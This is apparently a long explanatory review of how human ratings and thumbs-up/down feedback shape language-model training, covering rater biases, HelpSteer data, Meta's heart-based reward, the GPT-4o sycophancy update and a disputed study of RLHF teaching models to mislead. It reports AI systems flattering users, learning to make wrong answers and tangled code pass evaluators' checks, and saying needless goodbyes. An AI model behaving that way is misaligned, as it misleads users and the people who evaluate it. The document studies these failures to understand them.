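Crowdworkers marked errors in hesitant texts more than half as often as the researchers did, but less than a tenth as often in assertive texts. Of the three tones, the researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts and the fewest in the hesitant ones, perhaps because hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers' labels gave the opposite order, so anyone using them would conclude that assertive texts were the most accurate.

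The figures in the right-hand column are rough. If the 300 checked texts were spread evenly, each figure rests on about 60 of them, and a difference of three texts would shift it by five percentage points. The checkers also knew what the experiment was about. But in every style, the crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the checkers did, and the gap is too large for small samples to explain. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of texts, which worked out at over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on both texts and the list of errors.

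An assertive tone also led raters to miss a fault of presentation. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive texts, but crowdworkers marked it in 1.2%. An assertive tone therefore seems to make raters complain less in general, rather than simply swap one complaint for another, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The 0.68 is hard to interpret because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the text was. Readers probably find a good answer more persuasive, so some of the correlation may come from quality raising the assertiveness ratings. The comparison between hesitant and assertive instructions is better evidence because the researchers controlled the tone.

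Ease of reading may affect raters in the same way as confidence. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information processing fluency. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people were more likely to judge the easily read ones true. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes later research as showing that how easy a message is to read affects how people judge its quality, independently of its substance. In the pasta example, the false answer would gain credibility from its plain wording and the jargon-filled one would lose some, so a reader could report unclarity as wrongness without meaning to.

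The comparison of simple and complex texts is a partial test, and it found no such effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference too small to mean much. Difficult words can also make a writer seem knowledgeable, as Hosking and colleagues had expected, so perhaps two influences cancelled out. Print colour doesn't have this second influence, because readers can't learn anything about the writer from it. The raters may also have been able to understand the complex texts. The experiment doesn't show how raters judge an answer they can't follow at all.

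Length has a more consistent influence. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot responses and then judged their favourite from each conversation on seven qualities. People found a favourite more "factual and informative" the longer it was than its rivals, though the effect was small (0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length). Bias may not be the whole explanation, because long answers often do contain more information. But Chen and colleagues also counted the numbers and names in each response, as a crude measure of factual content, and found that the count had almost no relation to how factual people thought the response was.

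### Why correctness looks decisive in other data

The chip company Nvidia has published two datasets that seem to contradict all this. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 contractors rate 37,120 AI responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four separate qualities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, repeated the exercise with stronger models, about 1,000 raters and at least three raters per response. These are the correlations of each quality with helpfulness:

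| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

HelpSteer2 defines correctness broadly, and this accounts for much of the contrast between the crowdworkers and its raters, who appear to have cared about little else. The guidelines define a correct response as one that is free of mistakes and "covers everything required in the instruction", and the HelpSteer2 version calls the scale "Correctness/Completeness". One worked example asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The response copies the passage's first sentence, which is true, and gets 1 out of 4 for correctness because it isn't a summary.

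Under these rules, a completely irrelevant response gets 0 for correctness, so the tyre answer would fail. Hosking and colleagues counted the same verdict as a rater's mistake. A score for whether a response does what the user asked will inevitably resemble a score for whether it is helpful. HelpSteer2 raters could also tick separate boxes for incorrect and missing information, but the correlations use the combined score.

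Coherence is an equally imperfect measure of clarity. Its definition covers whether a human can follow the response, but also whether the response repeats itself, changes style or contradicts itself. Technical vocabulary falls under complexity, where a high score isn't a fault. A rater who knows some physics could give the jargon-filled answer about pasta full marks for correctness and coherence and a high score for complexity, and those scores wouldn't show that a novice couldn't follow the answer.

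The fall in coherence's correlation from 0.63 to 0.50 can also be explained by how few incoherent responses raters had to mark down. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, and Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness counted for more because nearly every response was already coherent. Raters also agreed much less about coherence (0.43) than about correctness (0.79), and noisy scores correlate less with other measures. A standard correction for that noise raises the 0.50 to about 0.62, which is still far below the figure for correctness.

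The other big difference is that each HelpSteer rater scored a response on every scale. In a side experiment, Hosking and colleagues also asked the people marking errors for an overall score. For almost every type of error, those scores tracked the marked errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. This can happen in two ways, which have opposite implications. A rater who dislikes a response may mark it down on every scale, which is called the halo effect. Or the checklist may draw a rater's attention to an error that they then sensibly take into account in the overall score.

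A rough calculation suggests that HelpSteer2 raters did carry their misjudgements from one scale to another. If two raters agree at 0.79, the average of three raters has a reliability of about

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

The agreement figure is the same for correctness and helpfulness. If raters' mistakes on the two scales were unrelated, the averages should correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. They correlate at 0.94. The formula is approximate and the excess is small, but the true ceiling should be lower still, since the two qualities aren't identical. This suggests that the mistakes are related, but it doesn't prove a halo effect, because a rater who overlooks a false statement will honestly overrate the response on both scales.

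The first HelpSteer dataset shows a similar pattern for correctness and coherence. All four qualities together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525 squared), so the other three add almost nothing to it. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, so it can add this little only if it overlaps heavily with correctness. The published figures imply a correlation between the two of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. By the variance formula in the last section, a developer would need at least twice as many responses to estimate their separate effects as if they were uncorrelated.

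That overlap could come from the raters or from the responses, as weak models tend to write text that is both wrong and muddled. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns against treating such raw correlations as evidence of a halo. Trained human raters' scores for different traits of an essay correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. Once a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and rater strictness, the remaining correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26. But when the researchers fitted the model to human and AI raters together, the human raters' remaining correlations rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, so the estimated size of a halo depends on how one measures it.

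The PRISM data have the same ambiguity, but they also contain some evidence that raters can distinguish between qualities. When people's judgements of the seven qualities were averaged for each of the 21 chatbots, the qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92, so a chatbot that seemed factual usually seemed creative and safe as well. Yet people who said a quality mattered to them gave higher ratings to chatbots that *other* people had found strong on that quality. This held after Chen and colleagues removed each chatbot's general reputation, and it disappeared when they paired people's priorities with the wrong qualities. A general halo effect would not produce that pattern. These are perceptions, though, and a chatbot could seem factual because its answers are long.

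Training may also have made the HelpSteer raters better than ordinary crowdworkers. Raters for the first dataset took a course and a test with 35 sample responses, and reviewers checked every annotation in both datasets. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia and its contractor also dropped raters who often disagreed with others, kept the three most similar sets of scores for each response, and discarded about half of all annotations. These steps improve agreement, but three raters can agree because they all missed the same mistake.

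Annotators often miss mistakes even when their task is to find them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines DeFacto, a dataset in which people had checked summaries against their source texts. A language model suggested further errors, and human annotators confirmed or rejected each one. This process found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent with the source. The original annotators needed no outside knowledge to find these, since they had the source text.

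### Noticing an error and acting on it

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how people treat errors when they use an assistant to make a decision. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each task had a list of firm requirements, which stayed on screen beside the assistant's answer. One of the three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their replies.

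Answers that broke a requirement scored only 0.35 points lower for usefulness on a seven-point scale, partly, it seems, because participants often missed the problem. After the experimenters pointed out the violations, participants said they had noticed the specific problem in 45% of the faulty answers. If only those participants had marked the answer down, their average deduction would have been about 0.8 points. Even a deduction that small may be reasonable, because participants were rating whether the answer gave "useful information for deciding on a final plan", and two of its three paragraphs were sound. But a developer with only the usefulness ratings would see little difference between a working plan and a faulty one.

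Participants' decisions are more informative than their ratings. Without the preliminary questions, they accepted 61% of the correct answers and 39% of the faulty ones unchanged. With the questions, they accepted 76% and 52%. People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent an average of 55 seconds reading the answer instead of 81. They were also more likely to keep a faulty paragraph if it dealt with something the assistant had asked about (72% against 59%) and less likely to name the fault in it (23% against 37%). Each of those paragraphs followed the participant's stated preference, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether being asked made the difference or whether the paragraphs suited people better. In either case, the exchange about preferences made people less likely to catch errors unrelated to those preferences.

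Participants usually acted on errors they noticed, but not on suspicions. They kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they kept it in 90% of cases, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%). Much of people's doubt about an answer may therefore never reach the company as feedback. Participants reported what they had noticed after learning the solution, so some may have overstated it.

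All the planted errors were broken requirements, and the facts in the answers matched their sources. The researchers had first tested both broken requirements and false facts in a pilot with 21 people, each of whom saw one of each. Six found the broken requirement and one found the false fact. They left false facts out of the main experiment because too few people would have noticed them for any difference to show.

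## What does a model learn from ratings that give no reason?

When raters overlook a false statement, a model doesn't learn from their ratings to avoid it. The best-documented cases suggest that training on such ratings mainly changes a model's manner. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful, ChatGPT became more flattering, and in an experiment on reading and programming, small models got better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. Other researchers dispute the last result. Meta trained only on positive reactions, and OpenAI hasn't separated the effects of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, so neither case directly shows what a model learns from a thumbs-down.

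### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a language model to earn more hearts. The team chose hearts because users give enough of them to train on, they are clearly positive, and people who give them tend to come back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of responses with hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. This was the study's only use of Meta users' thumbs-downs. The correlation would look the same whether users left after false, confusing or rude answers.

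The team built a reward model with the yes-or-no loss described in the first section, counting a heart as 1 and no heart as 0. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so they oversampled those until they made up 10% of a million training examples. The other 900,000 counted as negative, although a missing heart isn't a complaint, since most people don't give one even to a true, clear and polite answer.

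A missing heart therefore carries almost no information about faults. Suppose half of all answers are false and never get a heart, while the other half are true and get one 0.2% of the time. Learning that an answer has no heart would raise the chance that it is false from 50% to 50.05%. Nearly all a reward model can learn from such data is what earns a heart.

The reward model learned that well. In 5,000 later conversations, it scored 0.85 at telling responses with hearts from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. Yet it seemed poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, even though the team had noticed that users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for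 tone or style, and warned against using it alone because it would overweight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. The team tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success.

They then trained three versions of a language model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest.

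| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The rises are relative, so hearts went from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,100 and 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while some users presumably give hearts far more readily than others.

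Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed at 0.7. Han and colleagues describe the falls as 4% and 16%, but only the differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer a typical answer from the version without the heart reward to one from the version with the most weight on hearts about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but the team considered it reason enough to favour the smaller weight.

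Most visibly, responses became more positive and "bubbly" in tone, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

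The farewells came from the training data, where a response containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have a heart. People often give a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The user's satisfaction could explain both the heart and the goodbye, but the reward model had only the text and the heart, so it rewarded the goodbye. Because Meta assigned users at random, the new versions caused the rise in hearts. But the test compared whole models, so it can't separate the effect of cheerfulness from that of farewells.

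Han and colleagues had anticipated a related problem, that a rating at the end of a long conversation may be a reaction to something earlier in it. They also tested how much harder it is to learn from single ratings than from comparisons. They took a public set of pairwise preferences from Anthropic, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it was the preferred one and 0 if it wasn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs.

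That result offers limited reassurance about everyday ratings. The team chose at random which response to keep, so each one kept was as likely to have won as lost, and nothing earlier in the conversation could predict its label. The random choice removed the ambiguity that worried the team. In everyday use, someone might give a heart to a mediocre last message because the conversation was pleasant, or a thumbs-down to a good one because the conversation was frustrating.

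### Thumbs in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

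OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI said the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspected that these changes contributed. The company called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weight on the thumbs-based reward or compare the update with a version trained without that reward, so the size of the reward's contribution is unknown.

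A new reward can weaken an old one without replacing it. Suppose a user writes, "Pasta takes longer in the mountains because water boils hotter up there, right?" One answer warmly agrees, and another politely corrects the mistake. The primary reward is 0.2 points higher for the correction. The thumbs-based reward is 1 point higher for the agreement, because people like to hear that they are right. If the thumbs-based reward is added with a weight of 0.1, the correction still wins by 0.1 points. With a weight of 0.3, the agreement wins by 0.1.

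In this example, a user who resents an accurate correction gives it the same thumbs-down that another user gives a false answer. A reward model trained on both ratings is learning from one that penalizes a true answer and one that penalizes a false answer. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which may be true, but the problem can be that the chatbot contradicted the user.

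OpenAI's checks before the launch partly relied on the same kind of feedback. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses, and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the update, and most of the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* cites New York Times reporting that managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after tests showed users kept coming back. If people reward flattery, a test that counts their approval will favour a flattering model. Meta also used hearts both to train its model and to judge it, but its team found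 the farewells and the other problems by reading responses by hand and tracking helpfulness and safety separately.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each launch, try new models on volunteers, and take hands-on testing more seriously. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if users seemed happy. These measures should make it easier to catch a flattering model, but neither account mentions finding out why users give a thumbs-down.

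A single number for long-term satisfaction can also have many causes. A user may stay because a chatbot is accurate or because it is charming. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether users return can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's responses than heart reactions are.

Some bad habits are also hard to see in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and attributes this to small incentives in training. One "little goblin" might even charm a reader, and someone rating that answer alone would have no reason to object.

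### Making wrong answers convincing

Neither company reported whether its model's answers became less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and human approval separately, using models that were small for the time. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs.

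For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses without having to give a reason. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. People in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

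After training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers about texts and 10 students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The readers had three minutes and the full text, which was far too long to read in that time at about 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words). The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

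Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. These are the shares of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

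With the first of these rewards, readers misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't making less effort. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

In the reading task, wrong answers became more convincing partly because the arguments became more coherent. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and invented evidence that sounded relevant.

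In programming, worse presentation had the same effect. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow a program relied on their own simple tests, which were much like the tests the model had learned to pass. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. A student rejected the better program because its clear structure exposed the error, and accepted the worse one after it passed every test the student wrote.

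Unclarity therefore seems to have prevented some negative ratings, an effect that the noisy-OR model in the second section rules out. A developer who estimated average penalties from such ratings could conclude that people like unreadable code. The researchers didn't vary readability on purpose, so they can't say how much of the extra approval came from poor readability.

In a further experiment on 160 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training had not improved the explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Rewarding correctness can therefore make a model wrong less often without making it clearer.

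The evaluators judged only correctness, so their verdicts were less ambiguous than a thumbs-down. But presentation still influenced the evaluators, just as assertiveness influenced the crowdworkers in the last section.

### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. In the reading task, neither reward model received the text that the question was about, so neither could check an answer against it. The language model received only the beginning of the text, at most 482 tokens. GPT-4o, asked to check these shortened texts, classified about 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to give answers that sound right, even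 though it can't learn to give correct ones.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle it, and rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

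To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics removed it again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which undercuts their claim that the missing text fully explained the original pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed too. The critics also count a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues were concerned about any rise in approval without a matching rise in correctness.

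Chandna and colleagues published one version of their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They also say that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that they never rewarded the models for deceiving anyone. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper doesn't mention these choices. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the text, but it gives no reason for the omission. The critics add that human judges in the earlier research that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

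The critics have the stronger argument that the training wasn't standard, since a company that wanted correct answers about a document would normally let its models read it. But the reply is right that many people rate answers without checking the source, and a reward model that can't see the source is an extreme case of this. The experiment shows what can happen when the training process has no way to check the facts, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

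The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they have no direct evidence against the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs. They also didn't rerun the programming task. They found that roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. The evidence that unclear code can hide errors is therefore stronger than the evidence from the reading task. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more broadly that studies of deception and sycophancy in AI often read too much into model behaviour, partly because they include too few causal tests.

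The corrected run is also encouraging about ratings without reasons. Chatbot Arena users record only which response they prefer, yet a reward model trained on preferences of this kind helped a language model become more accurate once both models were given the text. Some of the improvement may have come from the rewritten prompt, which instructed the reward model to decide whether the answer was correct and marked which quotations really came from the text.

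## Does asking raters to name each fault solve the problem?

Asking raters to name each fault solves part of the problem. If raters mark which sentences are false and which are irrelevant, developers can train a separate reward for each fault. In the best-known experiment, this produced answers with fewer factual errors than training on overall preferences did. But that experiment contained almost no unclear text and had no label for tone, and raters in later studies often disagreed about which faults a text had. Even a complete list of an answer's faults doesn't show which one made a user press the thumbs-down.

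### Marking the faults in an answer

Fine-grained feedback names the type of fault and often marks where in the answer it occurs. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) tested whether a language model learns more from such feedback than from pairwise preferences. The model, T5-large, was small even for 2023. It answered factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question, so raters could check every answer against a fixed source.

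The researchers first trained the model on 1,000 answers written by people. The model then answered 3,353 more questions, and crowdworkers marked the faults in one answer to each. About 70 people had taken a qualifying test for this job, and the researchers chose 15 who did it well. Workers highlighted each faulty piece of text, labelled it, listed any missing information, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. The researchers sorted the labels into three types of fault:

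- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence
- facts that contradict the passages or don't appear in them
- missing information

The same workers also compared whole answers, four to a question, so that the researchers could train an ordinary reward model on overall preferences. Naming the faults and comparing the answers each took about six minutes per question. Naming the faults took no longer partly because comparing four long answers in every possible pair is also slow.

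Two workers independently marked the faults in each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was incomplete. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Nearly half of the clauses in the training data were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so two people labelling clauses at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Agreement of 83% is roughly two thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement.

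### One reward for each fault

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. Their relevance model covers irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. It receives the question and the answer, and gives each clause +1 if it finds no fault and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model scores each sentence the same way, but also receives the source passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score.

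The language model writes one token at a time, and the reward for token t is

r_t = Σ w_k · R_k − β · log(P / P₀)

The sum covers every reward model that scores a clause, sentence or answer ending at that token. R_k is the score from reward model k, and w_k is its weight (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness). P is the probability the language model now gives the token, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, so the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original probabilities.

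The paper illustrates this with a question close to the pasta example, whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer is false (water takes longer to boil there), and the second is true (it boils at a lower temperature). Both sentences get 0.3 for relevance. The false one then loses 0.5, for a total of −0.2, and the true one gains 0.5, for a total of 0.8. The whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. The ordinary reward model in the illustration gives a single score of −0.35 after the last word. With separate rewards, training can discourage the false sentence and encourage the true one.

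This depends on how well the reward models detect faults. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. But about 68% of the sentences in the factuality model's training data had no error, so a model that never reported an error would still have scored about 68% on similar data. If the test sentences had the same mix, the published scores imply that the model caught about 72% of the factual errors and that more than a third of the sentences it flagged had no error. Such mistakes can partly average out over thousands of training examples, but they would matter a great deal in explaining a single thumbs-down.

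The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous than judgements of one fault. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because people chose the preferred answers, while the researchers ranked completeness automatically, by how well the passage sentences each answer drew on matched those in the worker's corrected version. An automatic ranking is probably easier to predict than human choices.

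### What the training changed

The researchers then trained the language model with each kind of reward. These are the results on test questions, as scored by the three reward models:

| Training | Clauses without a relevance fault | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Overall preferences added | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
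| Separate rewards added | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Training on overall preferences made the answers more factual but less relevant. Training with separate rewards improved factuality about twice as much and did not change relevance. However, these scores are biased towards the version trained with separate rewards, because they come from the same reward models used to train it. A human check of 200 questions is better evidence, and it also found the fewest factual errors with separate rewards and the most irrelevance, repetition and incoherence after preference training. Workers judged the answer from the separate-rewards version more complete in 39 cases and the one from the preference-trained version more complete in 19, with the rest tied.

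When workers compared the same two versions on overall quality, the result was much closer. They preferred the version with separate rewards 61 times and the other 49 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and called 90 cases a tie. Removing faults that raters can name therefore did not clearly produce answers they liked better. The faults may matter little to an overall judgement, or workers may not notice them when they compare whole answers.

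### Rewards that compete

To see what each reward contributed, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with one reward missing. They scored these versions on a different set of questions:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
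| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Removing any one of the three rewards lowered the model's score on that reward, so the three sets of labels carry different information.

But reducing one kind of fault often increased another. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of clauses without a relevance fault rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, while the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. Some of this trade-off could come from how factuality is scored. An answer with one false sentence out of three scores 67%. Adding three true sentences from the passages raises the score to 83% without removing the false one. Consistent with this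 explanation, the version with the low weight on relevance wrote the longest answers and drew most heavily on the passages.

Somebody has to decide how much each fault should count, because workers listed the faults they found without saying which mattered most, and they didn't mark faults when they compared answers. Wu and colleagues chose weights that let all three rewards rise during training. This is a reasonable way to get a balanced model, but it doesn't estimate how much each fault bothers a reader.

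### Faults that the instructions kept apart

The labels look cleanly separated partly because the instructions let workers give each piece of text only one. If several applied, workers had to choose the one that came first in this order: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable, incoherent. A sentence that was both irrelevant and false therefore counted only as irrelevant, and workers didn't have to check whether it was true.

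This affected a lot of text, because 76% of the marked pieces fell into the group for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. When Wu and colleagues trained the factuality model, they left out sentences whose only faults were from this group, so that unchecked sentences wouldn't count as true. They also left such text out when they calculated factual error rates in the human check. But we can't tell from the data how often irrelevance and falsehood occur together, or whether raters confuse the two.

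The rules for unclarity are less consistent. According to the paper, workers checked facts only in text free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, so incoherent falsehoods would go unchecked. The written instructions, however, put incoherence last, so a worker who followed them would label an incoherent falsehood only as a factual error. In practice this made little difference, since only about 1% of the errors that workers labelled were incoherence, too few for the relevance model to learn much about unclarity.

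The definition of "incoherent" also fits unclarity poorly. It covers bad grammar and text that nobody could interpret, but also text that contradicts common sense, which is a form of wrongness. Of the faults in the pasta example, only the false claim about boiling has its own label. The jargon answer is grammatical and true, so a worker would probably leave it unmarked. The condescending answer has no suitable label either, although a worker might mark its remark about children as irrelevant.

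Other research on long answers has similar gaps. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), Sachdeva, Song and colleagues had experts in seven fields mark faults in answers from Reddit users and GPT-4. Their categories were false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevance, incompleteness and unhelpful references. None was for clarity or tone, and one expert used the references category to complain that an analogy between internet data and postal mail gave no idea of what the writer meant.

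### Reasons that users choose

Paid workers can follow several pages of instructions, but users of a product get a short menu. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 is an unusually open example, because Meta put it on a public website in August 2022 and later released many of the conversations. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users who gave a thumbs-down could choose "Off Topic / Ignoring me", "Nonsensical / Incorrect", "Rude / Inappropriate", "Looks like Spam / Ads" or "Other". The menu separates rudeness from other complaints but combines wrongness and unclarity in one option, so even a careful user couldn't tell Meta which of the two was the problem.

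Shuster and colleagues checked the feedback by showing some of the rated messages to three crowdworkers each. At least one of the three disliked the message in 79% of cases where the user had disliked it and 30% where the user had liked it. The users' ratings were therefore informative, but their reasons matched the crowdworkers' less well. For the smaller of two versions of the chatbot, users chose "off topic" for about 47% of their dislikes and "nonsensical or incorrect" for about 40%. Crowdworkers chose "off topic" for 73% of the messages they disliked and "nonsensical or incorrect" for 27%.

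A follow-up looked at many more messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had three crowdworkers judge each message and took the majority view. These are the shares that the majority considered good:

| User's feedback | Messages judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
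| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

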